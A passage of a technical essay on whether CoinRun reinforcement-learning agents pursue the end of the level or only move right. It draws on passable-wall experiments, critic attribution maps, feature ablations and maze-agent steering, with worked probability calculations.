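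Such features were more common in agents trained on more levels. Two raters judged between 4% and 53% of the features interpretable in agents trained on 100 levels, and between 70% and 96% in agents trained on 100,000. The researchers call these ratings subjective and noisy, but the agents' performance on new levels also rose, from about 63% to 99%. This supports the idea that agents trained on many levels learn to recognize objects, while agents trained on few levels rely on incidental details such as the background.

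To blind the agent to one kind of object, the researchers took its direction *v* and changed the weights of the following layer so that they first apply

*P* = *I* − *vv*ᵀ / ‖*v*‖²

This projection removes whatever part of the activity lies along *v* and leaves everything at right angles to it alone. The actor and the critic both draw on the later layers, so both lose the information. The researchers then ran each version of the agent on 10,000 levels and recorded which object it hit when it failed. They also ran the unedited agent in a version of the game with invisible saws. The failures, as percentages of all levels, were:

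| Agent | Saw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Blinded to saws | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Blinded to enemies moving left | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Unedited, saws invisible | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The first edit made deaths by saw about 34 times as common and had no measurable effect on deaths from other causes. The second raised deaths from left-moving enemies about 29-fold. It also raised deaths from right-moving enemies, probably because an enemy that the agent failed to notice as it approached may turn around and then hit the agent. Neither edit blinded the agent completely to its target. After the first edit, the agent still did much better than the unedited agent did with invisible saws, so the network must have other ways of detecting saws.

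The agent's continued reactions to other obstacles after researchers made it blind to saws fit both a right-mover and an end-seeker. A right-mover is defined by a list of reactions plus a default, so deleting one reaction would leave the others intact. An end-seeker would respond to the edit in the same way. It has to avoid saws because dying would prevent it from getting to the end wall, but it can't avoid a saw it doesn't see. Blindness to saws might reveal more in a game with several routes, which ordinary CoinRun levels lack, because an agent that was choosing among routes would start to prefer the ones with saws.

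The other features don't show whether the agent seeks the end of the level either. The same layer responds to coins and to long left-facing walls like the one at the end of a level. An actor that only moves right needs neither feature, but both help the critic predict when reward is near. The researchers calculated the attributions in their main examples for the critic, so the presence of a coin feature does not imply that the agent steers by coins.

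Some of the agent's failures show how closely its reactions depend on the current image. In one episode, an enemy passed in front of a saw and hid it while the agent was in the air. The agent drifted too far right, and by the time the saw reappeared, the agent couldn't avoid it. In another, the platform the agent was about to land on moved below the edge of the image, and the agent fell short. An agent that only moves right would make these mistakes, but so would an agent that seeks the end of the level and has no memory.

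### A level in which the two policies agree

This example uses an invented level to compare the right-mover and the end-seeker one decision at a time. The level is 40 tiles long, and the image shows eight tiles on either side of the character. There is a pit at tile 9, and an enemy paces between tiles 16 and 21. At tile 26 the ground rises to a platform too high for a single jump, but a crate in front of it serves as a step. The platform later slopes down to the end wall at tile 40, with the coin at tile 39.

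| Character at | What matters in the image | Right-mover | End-seeker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tile 0 | Flat ground only | Goes right by default | Goes right by default, since no end wall is in view |
| Tile 8 | Pit directly ahead | Jumps right over it | Jumps right over it |
| Tile 17 | Enemy two tiles ahead and approaching | Steps left to gain room, then jumps right over it | Steps left to gain room, then jumps right over it |
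| Tile 24 | Crate, with the high platform behind it | Jumps right onto the crate, then onto the platform | Jumps right onto the crate, then onto the platform |
| Tile 32 | End wall comes into view | Goes right by default | Goes right toward the wall |
| Tile 38 | Coin and end wall just ahead | Goes right and touches the coin | Goes right and touches the coin |

The two policies choose the same action at every point. Until tile 32, they also choose it for the same reason, because an end-seeker without memory has no end wall to steer toward. Over the last eight tiles, the end-seeker moves right to reach the wall, while the right-mover keeps moving right as before. The step left at tile 17 is a reaction to the enemy, and both policies would take it wherever the level ended.

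More levels of this kind would not help. Let *E* stand for the end-seeker and *R* for the right-mover. After seeing an agent choose actions *a*₁, …, *aₙ* in response to images *o*₁, …, *oₙ*, an observer should multiply the prior odds between the two policies by

∏ᵢ *P*(*aᵢ* | *oᵢ*, *E*) / *P*(*aᵢ* | *oᵢ*, *R*)

If a policy that seeks the end and one that only moves right give the same action probabilities for every image, the likelihood ratio between them is 1, whether the agent plays one level or 100,000. Rearranging the pit, the enemy and the platform changes the images and the actions, but the ratio stays at 1 as long as every route leads right. An observer who began by thinking the end-seeker more likely should still think so, but with no more confidence than before.

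### How much skill there is to explain

Cobbe and colleagues' blind policy reached the coin on about half of ordinary levels, so reaching the end of a level is weak evidence that an agent is seeking it.

Completing the other half of the levels does take skill. If a level has *n* hazards and an agent gets past each independently with probability *q*, it completes the level with probability *qⁿ*. With five hazards, an agent that completes half of the levels has *q* ≈ 0.87, while one that completes 98.3%, like the best agent in the generalization experiment, has *q* ≈ 0.997. The chance of failing at a hazard falls from about 13% to about 0.3%. With ten hazards, it falls from about 7% to about 0.2%. The comparison is rough because the two scores come from different versions of the game and real hazards are neither independent nor equally hard, but training clearly makes the agent much better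 at getting past hazards.

The agent has to get better at handling each hazard. In this simple model, a policy can complete nearly every level by handling each hazard well enough in isolation, so knowledge of the end isn't needed to explain its success. The run with invisible saws supports this. Hiding that one kind of hazard caused the agent in that run to fail nearly a third of all levels, so a large part of its success depended on reacting to saws.

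In an example from Armstrong and colleagues, the standard agent makes no progress because it avoids hazards. On a level with monsters near the coin, it stays stuck on the left and does not approach them. Armstrong and colleagues also retrained an agent to seek the coin, and that agent jumps straight to the coin and collects it before the monsters arrive. They describe the standard agent as too afraid to go near the monsters, and apologize for the anthropomorphism.

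The standoff fits a right-mover slightly better than an end-seeker. CoinRun has no penalty for dying, so an agent that cares only about reaching the end wall gains nothing by waiting forever and might as well risk death. A rule such as "stay away from monsters" can indefinitely outweigh the habit of going right, because the rule does not compare outcomes. But training is imperfect, and an end-seeker that had often lost coins by rushing at monsters might also have learned to keep too far away from them. The standoff is also a single example, which the group selected to show off its own method, so it is weak evidence.

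### Going left to get to the end

Flexibility would count as evidence of pursuing an end if the agent, like James's frog, gave up its usual direction when the end required it. The invented level would require this if the only crate leading up to the high platform stood some distance behind the character. An agent that only moves right would get stuck, like James's filings against the card. If an agent instead turned around, climbed up and continued to the end, reactions to hazards plus a default of going right would not explain its behavior.

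A single turn to the left would not show that a CoinRun agent is pursuing an end. James describes an experiment in which physiologists put acid on the right knee of a headless frog. The frog wipes it off with its right foot, and if that foot is amputated, it often uses the left one instead. Some of his contemporaries concluded that the frog wipes in order to remove the acid, since a mere mechanism would only move the stump. But a second reflex, set off when the irritation continues, could produce the same movement. A CoinRun agent might likewise have a habit of backing away when it is stuck, or might sometimes press left because it samples its actions from a probability distribution. To count as pursuing an end, it would have to go left more often when the left route leads to that end than when it leads nowhere.

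An agent that makes the detour might still be seeking the rightmost point rather than the end of the level, since both goals require the same detour. A level that ends on the agent's left would distinguish the two, but ordinary training gives an agent no practice with such levels. The interpretability researchers found that their coin feature hardly responded in the left half of the image, because coins never appear there. The same must be true of the end wall, which is always ahead of the character. An agent that turned left toward the wall would be doing something it had never been rewarded for.

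## What the agent does at the end wall and beyond it

When the end wall is solid, an agent heading for the wall and an agent heading right stop in the same place. To tell them apart, Langosco and colleagues changed the game so that the character could pass through the wall. Their agent, trained in the ordinary way, reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time.

The group ran the test because it doubted its own description of the agent. It had proposed that the agent's behavioral objective was to navigate to the right-hand end of the level, but acknowledged that other objectives, such as navigating toward a tall wall that faces left, would explain the same runs. The group used the passable wall to compare these explanations directly and concluded that the actor follows "move right" rather than "move to wall".

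### The actor and the critic at the passable wall

The coin cannot have been in its usual place beside the end wall during these passages, because touching it would have ended the episode. Apart from the missing coin, the approach may have looked normal until the agent touched the wall.

The critic's estimate of future reward rose as the character approached the wall. In Langosco and colleagues' plot, it peaked near step 35, when the character was just to the left of the wall. The network evidently still recognized the end of the level, so a failure to see the wall does not explain why the agent went through it. The group says the critic learned a location and the actor learned a direction.

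In training, reward always arrived beside the end wall, so a critic that predicts well must give its highest estimates there, even if the actor only moves right. The peak is therefore not evidence that the agent had a goal of stopping there. During play, the actor alone chooses the actions. If the agent had instead looked one step ahead and picked whichever action led to the highest estimate, it would have turned back near the wall.

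Later papers made little use of the result. Shah and colleagues still describe the goal as "reaching the end of the level". Armstrong and colleagues define the substitute goal as a reward of 1 when the agent first gets to the right of the level, which does not distinguish seeking the end wall from only moving right.

### How much 114 passages establish

Suppose the agent stops at a passable wall with probability *p*, independently each time. The chance that it goes through 114 times in a row is (1 − *p*)^114. Setting this equal to 5% gives the largest *p* that the result leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

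*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/114) ≈ 0.026

The agent therefore stops at no more than about 2.6% of the passable walls it reaches. An agent that stopped at 5% of them would have a 0.3% chance of producing this record.

The limit is valid only if the trials are independent. If the 114 passages came from only 20 different levels, and the agent always did the same thing on the same level, there would be only 20 independent trials and the limit would rise to about 14%. The limit also applies only to the networks tested. Training starts from random weights, so another run could produce an agent that behaves differently at the wall. Langosco and colleagues found that their agents failed in the same general way across several random seeds, which is some reassurance. But if all 114 passages came from one network, they amount to a single observation of what this kind of training produces.

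A count of passages also does not measure hesitation. The agent samples its actions from probabilities, so it will eventually get through a passable wall as long as it presses right more often than left. An agent that hesitated for 50 steps first would still count as having gone through. The 2.6% is therefore an upper limit on how often the agent stops for good. The agent could be slightly attracted to the wall and still get through every time, so the time it spends beside the wall would be a more sensitive measure of that attraction.

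### An end-seeker that never learned to stop

An agent that seeks the end of the level and can stop and turn around would stay beside the passable wall, so the result is strong evidence that the agent did not learn that policy. It is less clear whether ordinary CoinRun would ever produce such a policy. Training episodes ended when the agent touched the coin, so it never had to slow down near the wall or stay there. Discounting rewards also gave it a slight incentive to arrive at full speed.

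Stopping also takes skill because the character has momentum. For this reason, Armstrong and colleagues gave their retrained agent the last two images instead of one. Langosco's agent sees only one image, so it cannot tell how fast it is moving. Even if it stopped pressing right at the correct place, the character might slide past the wall's position.

Once past the end wall, the agent would have it on its left, where it had never seen an end wall or practiced walking to one. Even an agent that seeks the end of the level could keep moving right out of habit. Its failure to return would then reflect a lack of skill rather than a different goal.

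The candidates make these predictions when no coin is in view:

| Policy | At a solid end wall | At a passable end wall |
|---|---|---|
| End-seeker able to stop and turn | Stays beside it | Stays beside it |
| End-seeker trained only to approach from the left | Stays, because the wall blocks it | Probably goes through and carries on |
| Rightmost-seeker | Stays, because the wall blocks it | Goes through if there is room beyond |
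| Right-mover | Stays, because the wall blocks it | Goes through |

Let *o* be the probability that an end-seeker produced by this training would overshoot every time, and let *s* be the probability that any other end-seeker stops at a given wall. The probability of 114 passages in a row, if the agent is an end-seeker, is

*o* + (1 − *o*)(1 − *s*)^114

Even if *s* is only 10%, the second term is less than one in 100,000, so the total is practically *o*. A right-mover goes through every time, so the result multiplies the odds that the agent is a right-mover rather than an end-seeker by about 1/*o*. The odds double if half of all trained end-seekers would overshoot, and increase tenfold if only a tenth would. Another thousand passages would hardly change either figure, because the remaining uncertainty is about what a trained end-seeker can do.

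Since training gave the agent no occasion to stop, *o* is probably not small. But this explanation leaves little of the original claim, because an "end-seeker" that heads for the wall only from the left, cannot stop there and does not come back is hard to tell from a right-mover. The only difference is that, over the last few tiles, the end-seeker presses right in response to the wall, while the right-mover would do so anyway. The 114 passages contain no evidence that this agent could go to the wall from the other side, as a full end-seeker would.

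The test does not distinguish a right-mover from a rightmost-seeker, because both continue once the wall is open. It also does not rule out that the agent seeks the end of the level in one common sense, the furthest point the character can reach. An agent with that goal is a rightmost-seeker. By that definition, opening the wall moved the end further right, and the agent would have gone through because it was still heading there.

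### What lay beyond the wall

Langosco and colleagues do not say what lay beyond the wall or how long they followed the agent after it went through. Both details matter for judging whether the agent merely overshot. If they stopped watching after a step or two, momentum alone could explain what they saw. It could not explain the agent staying beyond the wall for several hundred steps, although the agent might still have lacked the skill to return.

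The terrain beyond the wall matters because an agent's behavior in an unfamiliar scene may reflect confusion more than any goal. Ordinary ground with saws and gaps would have tested whether the agent kept its skills while moving away from the wall. An empty strip would have given it nothing to react to, and a second barrier close behind the first would have stopped every policy again. With a drop behind the wall, the agent might have died before it could turn around.

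The group published the code for its modified games and its training, so an experimenter could repeat the work with the same setup and record these details. The experimenter could also start the character at rest beyond the wall, which would remove the effect of momentum.

### Jumping against a solid wall

When the wall is solid and the coin is somewhere else, the agent stays at the end of the level. In Armstrong and colleagues' example, the standard agent jumps up and down against the right-hand wall with the coin visible on the ground behind it. They write that it does this forever, which in practice means until the 1,000-step limit. If it reaches the wall in about 100 steps, it spends the other 900 there. Shah and colleagues' DeepMind agents also stay there without reward until time runs out.

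Armstrong and colleagues placed their retrained agent, which had learned to seek the coin, in the same situation, and it went back and collected the coin. The standard agent therefore had a route away from the wall but did not take it.

Armstrong and colleagues take the jumping to confirm that the standard agent is pursuing the substitute reward. The jumping is good evidence that the agent is not pursuing the coin. But the agent gets the substitute reward, as they define it, only once, when it first reaches the right of the level. After that, it gets no more reward whether it jumps for 900 steps, stands still or walks away, so the jumping is consistent with their reward function but can't be predicted from it.

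An end-seeker that values being at the wall would stay there. Its jumping would need a separate explanation, which its training could easily provide. Langosco's group trained its agent with a small bonus for keeping its action probabilities spread out, a common way to make an agent try different things, and Armstrong and colleagues followed the same training method. When several actions do equally well, this bonus favors a mixture of them, and beside the coin, running right and jumping right would usually both have earned the reward.

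If the agent has only learned to move right, that is enough to explain why it jumps at the end wall. Levels contain crates and ledges that the character must jump onto, and the end wall resembles a ledge that is too high. An agent that handles such obstacles by jumping and pressing right will do the same at the wall. It has no memory of earlier attempts and sees much the same image after each failure, so it keeps jumping.

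Nor does staying near the wall require any preference for the place, as a simple model shows. Suppose that at each step the agent moves right with probability *r* and left with probability *l*, by the same distance, and otherwise stays where it is. A solid wall blocks it on the right. If *r* is larger than *l*, the agent's position settles into a pattern in which the probability of being at least *k* steps away from the wall is

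(*l* / *r*)^*k*

With *r* = 0.6 and *l* = 0.05, the agent is three or more steps from the wall only about 0.06% of the time, or about half a time step out of 900. An observer would see the agent hardly ever leave the wall. If the wall were passable, the same agent would move right at an average of 0.55 steps per time step.

The passable wall is much more informative than the solid one, because an agent that stays at a solid wall may value the place or may be unable to continue. Making the wall passable rules out the second explanation. Langosco's agent left as soon as it could continue. The agent that Armstrong and colleagues trained by the same recipe would probably leave too, though they did not test this.

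### Uncertainty beside the wall

Some evidence suggests that the wall affects the agent's choice of actions. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) trained one agent on ordinary CoinRun and an expert agent on levels with moved coins. They let the first agent play 1,000 levels with moved coins and handed control to the expert at any step where the first agent's uncertainty was too high. They measured uncertainty in five ways, including the probability of the most likely action and the entropy of the action probabilities, which is highest when every action is equally likely.

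The agent was most often uncertain enough to ask for help when it reached the far right wall, and it rarely asked when it came across the coin mid-level. Handing control to the expert at random moments worked significantly better than any of the five measures, probably because the expert then stepped in before the agent had run past the coin.

Trinh and colleagues suggest the agent may realize that there is no coin and that the level is not ending as expected. If their agent, like Langosco's, has no memory, it cannot notice that a level is going on too long. It could only be reacting to an image of an end wall without a coin, which it would hardly ever have seen in training.

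The agent also has more chances to ask for help at the wall, because it can stay there for hundreds of steps. Its uncertainty there cannot have been both extreme and long-lasting. Trinh and colleagues set their thresholds from the agent's behavior on ordinary levels, so that a threshold at the 10th percentile would trigger a request on 10% of ordinary steps. On the levels with moved coins, the agent asked for help at nearly the same rate. If it had spent half its steps at the wall and been below the threshold on all of them, it would have asked for help on at least 50% of its steps.

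A strict right-mover has no reason to become uncertain at the end wall, so the finding suggests that the real network's behavior is less uniform than always moving right. But it isn't evidence that the agent seeks the end. An agent trying to stay at the wall should have settled on actions that keep it there, and the missing coin alone could explain the loss of confidence. If Langosco's agent was similarly uncertain, it may have paused before some of its 114 passages, but it still made all of them.

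### Agents with memory

Langosco and colleagues ran the passable-wall test on an agent without memory. Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) also used an agent without memory in *Understanding RL Vision*, where they made it blind to saws. Shah and colleagues trained agents with memory but tested them only with a solid wall. No one seems to have published a passable-wall test of an agent with memory.

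An agent with a recurrent network could remember that it had just gone through the end wall, even after the wall had left its view, and could infer its speed from successive images. If it still kept moving right, neither forgetting the wall nor misjudging its speed would explain this well. But it might still be unable to turn back, because its training would have given it no more practice at turning back than Langosco's agent had.

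## What the network's internals respond to

Even if an agent runs through a passable wall every time, it might have been heading for the wall and lacked the skill to stop or come back. Examining the network's internals avoids part of this problem. An agent that seeks the end of the level must detect the end wall and use that information to choose actions, while an agent that only moves right needs to do neither. If seeing the wall makes the network more likely to press right, the wall is guiding the agent's actions, even if the agent could never find its way back from the far side.

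It is much easier to show that a network registers the wall than that it steers by it. In the network that Langosco and colleagues trained, the actor and the critic share most of their image-processing layers. Those layers may pick out the end wall only because the critic needs it to predict reward. The actor gives each action *a* a score *z*ₐ and turns the scores into probabilities:

*P*(*a*) = exp(*z*ₐ) / Σ_b exp(*z*_b)

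If the wall adds the same amount to every score, the probabilities don't change. The network then detects the wall, but this doesn't affect the actor's choice of action.

A wall that changes the actor's probabilities may not be attracting the agent, because a right-mover also has to respond to walls to jump onto ledges and crates. *Understanding RL Vision* lists separate features for short and long left-facing walls in the same layer. If a wall makes the agent more likely to jump, that fits a right-mover, but if it shifts the balance between going right and going left, that would be evidence for an end-seeker.

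### The critic's estimate at the end of the level

Most of the published measurements concern the critic, which estimates future reward. Langosco and colleagues gave it 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, some with a coin in view and some without. Its average estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no significant difference at any stage.

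Ordinary levels could not have shown this, because the coin and the end wall always appear together. *Understanding RL Vision* illustrates the difficulty with a critic whose estimate should rise by 2 percentage points when the end comes into view. If the wall contributes *w* and the coin contributes *c*, training fixes only the sum:

*w* + *c* = 2

The critic could assign 1 point each to the coin and the wall, or 3 to the coin and −1 to the wall. Showing the two objects separately distinguishes these cases, since an image of the end without a coin gives the wall's contribution, *w*, and an image of a coin in mid-level gives the coin's, *c*. In the data from Langosco and colleagues, *c* is close to zero. This analysis assumes that the two contributions add up. A small effect of the coin could also easily go undetected, because the 950 images are divided among several stages and two conditions.

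To see which parts of the image affected the critic's estimate, the group made attribution maps. For each pixel, they calculated the estimate's gradient, which is how fast the estimate changes with the pixel's color. They averaged this over the color channels, divided each map by its largest absolute value and blurred the result. The end wall stood out at least as much as the coin, both on training levels and on levels with moved coins. The coin, enemies and saws stood out only occasionally.

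Langosco and colleagues looked only at the size of the gradient, because its sign was often hard to understand and saws sometimes seemed to raise the estimate. From the maps alone, they conclude that the wall appears to matter more than the coin, though the coin may still matter somewhat.

A gradient also describes only the effect of a tiny change, so it may not predict the effect of deleting a whole wall. The group scaled each map to its own maximum, so every map has a bright spot, even if the critic's estimate hardly depends on anything in the image. Blurring tends to make a tall wall stand out more than a coin that covers a few pixels.

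Even a complete understanding of the critic would not show what the actor seeks, because deleting the critic after training would not change any of the agent's actions. When the wall was passable, the actor continued past the point where the critic's estimate peaked.

The critic does influence the actor during training, however. After each step, PPO calculates how much better things turned out than the critic predicted:

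δ = reward + 0.999 × *V*(next image) − *V*(current image)

Generalized advantage estimation credits an action with the prediction error δ from its own step plus those from later steps, each multiplied by 0.999 × 0.95 ≈ 0.949 for every step of delay. This weight halves about every 13 steps, so an action taken 100 steps before the agent touches the coin gets only about 0.5% of the δ from that touch. Actions far from the coin get most of their credit from rises in the critic's estimate soon afterward.

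A critic that responds to the end wall reinforces actions that bring the wall into view. On ordinary levels, these are nearly always moves to the right, and the actor chooses them before the wall is visible. The critic's high estimates at the wall may therefore have helped train the actor to move right when no wall is visible, as an agent that only moves right would.

### The earlier analysis with moved coins

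In a 2021 post, jbkjr and Langosco had already examined whether the critic still values a coin that the actor runs past. They used the tools from *Understanding RL Vision*, which attribute the critic's value estimate to features of the image. The coin appeared to raise the estimate on ordinary levels, but generally not on levels where it had been moved.

jbkjr and Langosco also searched again for features. On ordinary levels, one feature had clearly picked out coins. With moved coins, several features picked out coins, some of them along with saws or colored ground. They call these results "somewhat inconclusive" and suggest that how the network detects coins depends on their surroundings. This fits an incident in *Understanding RL Vision*, in which the critic's estimate jumped from 95% to 98% for a single step because the network misidentified a curved yellow-brown shape in the background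 as a coin. The shape was next to a wall, as every coin was in training.

A plot of the critic's estimate over one whole episode was clearer. The estimate may have reacted to the coin, but it rose far more when the agent was about to reach the far right wall. Adam Shimi asked in the comments whether the researchers had tried this with more than one episode. The later comparison of 950 images partly addresses his question.

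Jacob Hilton, the main contributor to *Understanding RL Vision*, raised several problems with the reanalysis, including that the levels with moved coins lacked the velocity squares that the published network had trained with. This could affect the search for features as well as the agent's behavior. A white velocity square meant that the character was running right at full speed. The published coin feature also responded strongly to white squares, so removing the squares took away one of the things that activated it.

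Hilton objected mainly to how jbkjr and Langosco had selected the features. The tools reduce the network's activity to a few directions that account for most of the attribution. jbkjr and Langosco chose these directions using levels with moved coins, then measured attribution on the same kind of level. A coin direction that still contributed a little might have been too weak to be selected, and so would have seemed absent. Hilton suggested choosing the directions on ordinary levels and measuring their attribution on the modified ones.

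If the coin's attribution really did fall, there are two possible causes, because attribution is roughly a feature's activity multiplied by the critic's sensitivity to it. The network may no longer detect a coin in the middle of a level, or it may detect the coin but the critic gives it less weight. Hilton expected a mixture of the two and proposed checking.

He also warned against reading too much into the image patches used to label features. The patches are the most extreme examples, so coins may appear in most of them even if coins have little effect on the feature. In the original study, every example for one feature contained a saw, but the feature often responded to platforms without saws.

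The 950-image comparison avoids the selection problem because it uses the critic's output directly. It doesn't show whether the network fails to recognize a moved coin or recognizes it and gives it no weight. Hilton's objections also concern the coin, and they leave the end of the level as the only explanation for the rise in the estimate there. But that rise is in the critic's estimate, and the attributions shown in the post are also for the critic, or value function. Rohin Shah wrote in his newsletter summary that both the policy and the value function pay much more attention to the right wall than to the coin, but the attributions don't cover the policy.

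### Uncertainty at the wall and a helper that reads the network

Trinh and colleagues studied the actor's side of the network. They found that their agent's uncertainty about what to do triggered requests for help most often at the far right wall. To find out how much a better strategy for requesting help could achieve, they trained two helper policies to decide at each step whether the agent or an expert should act. Both trained on levels with moved coins, which the original agent had never seen. One helper received the game image, and the other received the activity of the second-to-last layer of the agent's policy network.

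| Helper's input | Asked for help, coin present | Asked for help, coin absent |
|---|---|---|
| Game image | 11.4% | 0% |
| Agent's internal features | 6.1% | 13.4% |

The helper given the image called in the expert when the coin appeared. The helper given the internal features tended to call in the expert near ledges, wherever the coin was. Many of the coins in its training lay on ledges, so calling in the expert there often led to a coin and didn't require information about the coin's location.

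Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin. The result makes this plausible but doesn't establish it, because a helper that does well by detecting ledges would gain little from using a faint signal about coins. A more direct test would be to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts one fact from a layer's activity, such as whether a coin is in view.

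Probe accuracy also depends on the layer. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a summary of a master's thesis from the University of Cape Town, reports probes of an agent in Heist, a Procgen game with keys, locks and a gem. The probes identified the agent's current target with 99.3% accuracy in one of the later image-processing layers but 76.8% in the last layer before the output. If CoinRun networks discard information similarly, a coin could be much easier to detect halfway through the network than where Trinh and colleagues looked.

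Their conclusion also conflicts with their suggestion that the agent becomes uncertain at the wall because it detects that the coin is missing. An agent cannot detect this if its internal state does not represent coins. In another of their experiments, an anomaly detector learned the range of internal features that occur on ordinary levels and triggered a request for help when new features fell far outside that range. The requests occurred throughout the level, with no apparent connection to the coin. If an end wall without a coin produced especially unusual features, the requests should have been concentrated there.

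The uncertainty may come from how training episodes ended. The character usually touched the coin before spending any time against the wall, so how the actor responds to an image of the character pressed against the wall depends on how the network happens to generalize.

The network's uncertainty at the wall is about as likely if it learned to seek the wall as if it learned to move right, so it should hardly change the odds between the two. A network could follow a rule of moving right on every training image and still give a spread of probabilities on images that training never included. It could also seek the end reliably and have learned nothing about what to do after arriving.

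### A goal location that researchers could edit

Researchers have found better evidence of an internal target in a maze agent. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied one of the networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese in a maze. During training, this network's cheese was placed at random within the 5-by-5 region in the upper right corner. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes headed for the corner.

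Mini and colleagues studied about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and the corner diverged. Always guessing that the agent would reach the cheese was right 71.4% of the time, while a model that used three distances between the cheese, the corner and the fork in the route was right 82.4% of the time. The straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese helped predict the choice even after the researchers accounted for walking distance, which suggests that seeing the cheese nearby draws the agent toward it.

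The researchers found 11 channels, out of 128 about halfway through the network, whose activity marked the position of the cheese. Each channel is a 16-by-16 grid whose cells correspond to places in the maze. To test whether these channels influenced behavior, the researchers replaced the channels' activity with activity recorded in a different maze. The agent's most likely action at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affected the choice mainly, but not entirely, through the position of the cheese.

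The researchers then set just one of the layer's 32,768 values, a single point in one channel, to a large positive number. The agent often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. The researchers could not send it everywhere, and it was harder to steer to places far from its usual route to the corner. Editing all 11 channels worked slightly better than editing one, and moving the actual cheese worked better still, so the network probably has other ways of tracking the cheese.

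The results are less clear for the corner, the closest counterpart to the end of a CoinRun level. Mini and colleagues recorded the network's activity in a maze and in a version of it whose upper right corner extended higher, then calculated the difference in activity. Adding this difference to the network's activity made the agent more likely to head for the corner. Subtracting it did not make the agent less likely to do so, as it should have if the agent depended on this signal to find the corner. Perhaps the network has other ways of producing the same behavior, or the agent heads up and right partly by default.

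*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, a student project on the same kind of agent, describes channels that indicate which way to go. When the cheese is in the upper right region, the path they indicate leads to it. When the cheese is elsewhere, they often indicate the path to the upper right instead. So even in a maze, some of what looks like an internal goal may be closer to a signal for direction.

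### The same kind of edit in CoinRun

For CoinRun, a comparable result would be an edit to the network's representation of the end wall that changed which way the agent went. *Understanding RL Vision* has already located a feature for long left-facing walls in the layer where its authors blinded the agent to saws. Its network weights and tools are public. The same method could remove the wall feature, after which one could measure the actor's preference for going right on images that show the end wall:

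*D* = ln [*P*(right) / *P*(left)]

Here *P*(right) and *P*(left) include the diagonal jumps in each direction. Suppose an unedited agent goes right with probability 0.80 and left with probability 0.05. Then *D* = ln 16 ≈ 2.77. If removing the wall feature changes these probabilities to 0.60 and 0.15, *D* falls to ln 4 ≈ 1.39, which means that half of the preference for going right depended on the wall. For a right-mover, *D* should stay about the same after the removal, though the agent might jump less.

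Counting completed levels, as the researchers did after blinding the agent to saws, would probably not show the effect of blinding it to the end wall. An agent that seeks the end but has no memory must go right by default whenever the wall is out of view, so it would probably still finish most levels if it could never see the wall.

A more demanding edit would insert the wall signal on the character's left. If the agent then turned left, the network would be steering by the wall's position, which an agent that only moves right would not do. If the agent did not turn left, the evidence would be weaker, because the network's later layers can treat the two sides of the image differently and had no chance in training to learn what an end wall on the left means. The maze agent's network had a reason to learn to use the cheese's position, because the cheese could lie in various directions from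 the agent.

Any such edit needs a control, because a large enough disturbance will change almost any network's behavior. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used one with an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. The researchers used probes to find how the network represented its plans, then edited those representations to make it follow a different plan. In the third layer, edits meant to change the agent's own route succeeded 98.8% of the time, while edits based on randomly initialized probes succeeded 27.8% of the time. For CoinRun, suitable controls would be removing a random direction of similar strength and removing the feature for short walls.

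The opposite approach is to look for the mechanism that makes the agent run right. One proposal is to train a new CoinRun agent with the coin always at the end and trace the circuit (the set of connected parts of the network) that makes it run right. Path patching would record the activity along one route through the network as it processes one image, then copy that activity in as it processes another, to see whether the action changes. Causal scrubbing would replace everything that should be irrelevant if the proposed circuit is correct and check whether the agent still runs right. Saved copies of the network from different points in training would show how the circuit formed. One could also retrain the agent to go after the coin and track how the circuit changes.

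If the parts of the network that make the agent press right took no input from the features that respond to the wall, even when the wall was in view, the agent would be one that only moves right, in its mechanism as well as its behavior. If they did take such input, the next step would be to test whether that input raised or lowered the agent's preference for going right.

The project looks feasible, though not easy, because the networks are small compared with the language models in which researchers have traced circuits. A common technique that generates an image to activate a chosen part of a network produced only featureless clouds of color in CoinRun, except in the first layer. Attempts to strengthen the saw edit could not make agents more than about 50% blind to saws without damaging other abilities. A network with several ways of detecting saws may also have several ways of detecting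 walls, so an edit with no effect could have missed some of them.

The Heist thesis suggests another way to do it. Its agent used the same channels for all its targets, with different levels of activity for each, rather than dedicated channels like those Mini and colleagues found. But setting the activity to zero in chosen regions of the maze reliably kept the agent out of them, although nothing blocked its way. In CoinRun, one could zero the activity for the part of the image that contains the end wall, without first finding an "end" channel. Zero is within the Heist network's normal range of activity, so this edit is easier to interpret than some of the thesis's other edits, which needed very large values.

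### Studies of CoinRun agents

*Saliency as causality*, an unfinished and undated draft, comes closest to this kind of test on a CoinRun agent. It examines the causes of the agent's actions, which most of the earlier work did not. The agent has memory, and the researchers trained a second network to simulate the game so that they could trace the causes of an action back through both the agent and its surroundings. In one example, just before the agent jumped, a saw contributed to its decision to jump. When the researchers swapped the agent's internal directions for saws and crates, the agent landed on saws much more often. The draft leaves the statistics for this increase blank, and it does not examine the end wall.

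Attention maps alone are unlikely to show whether an agent seeks the end of the level or only moves right. Pandev (2025), in *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, trained five kinds of agent on CoinRun and mapped which parts of the image influenced them. An agent that received extra reward for encountering the unexpected came to focus on platform edges and collectible objects, while another agent's focus stayed diffuse. Pandev compared how widely the agents' attention spread but did not test whether the end wall affected which way they moved. The agents also trained on only 10 levels, so they could have learned where each one ends without learning either to recognize an end wall or to keep moving right on a new level. *Understanding RL Vision* reports that the critic of an agent trained on 100 levels seemed to have memorized how many steps remained.

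No one appears to have published an experiment that edits the end-wall feature in a CoinRun agent or measures how that feature affects the actor's choice between left and right.

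## What formal definitions of goal-directedness say about moving right

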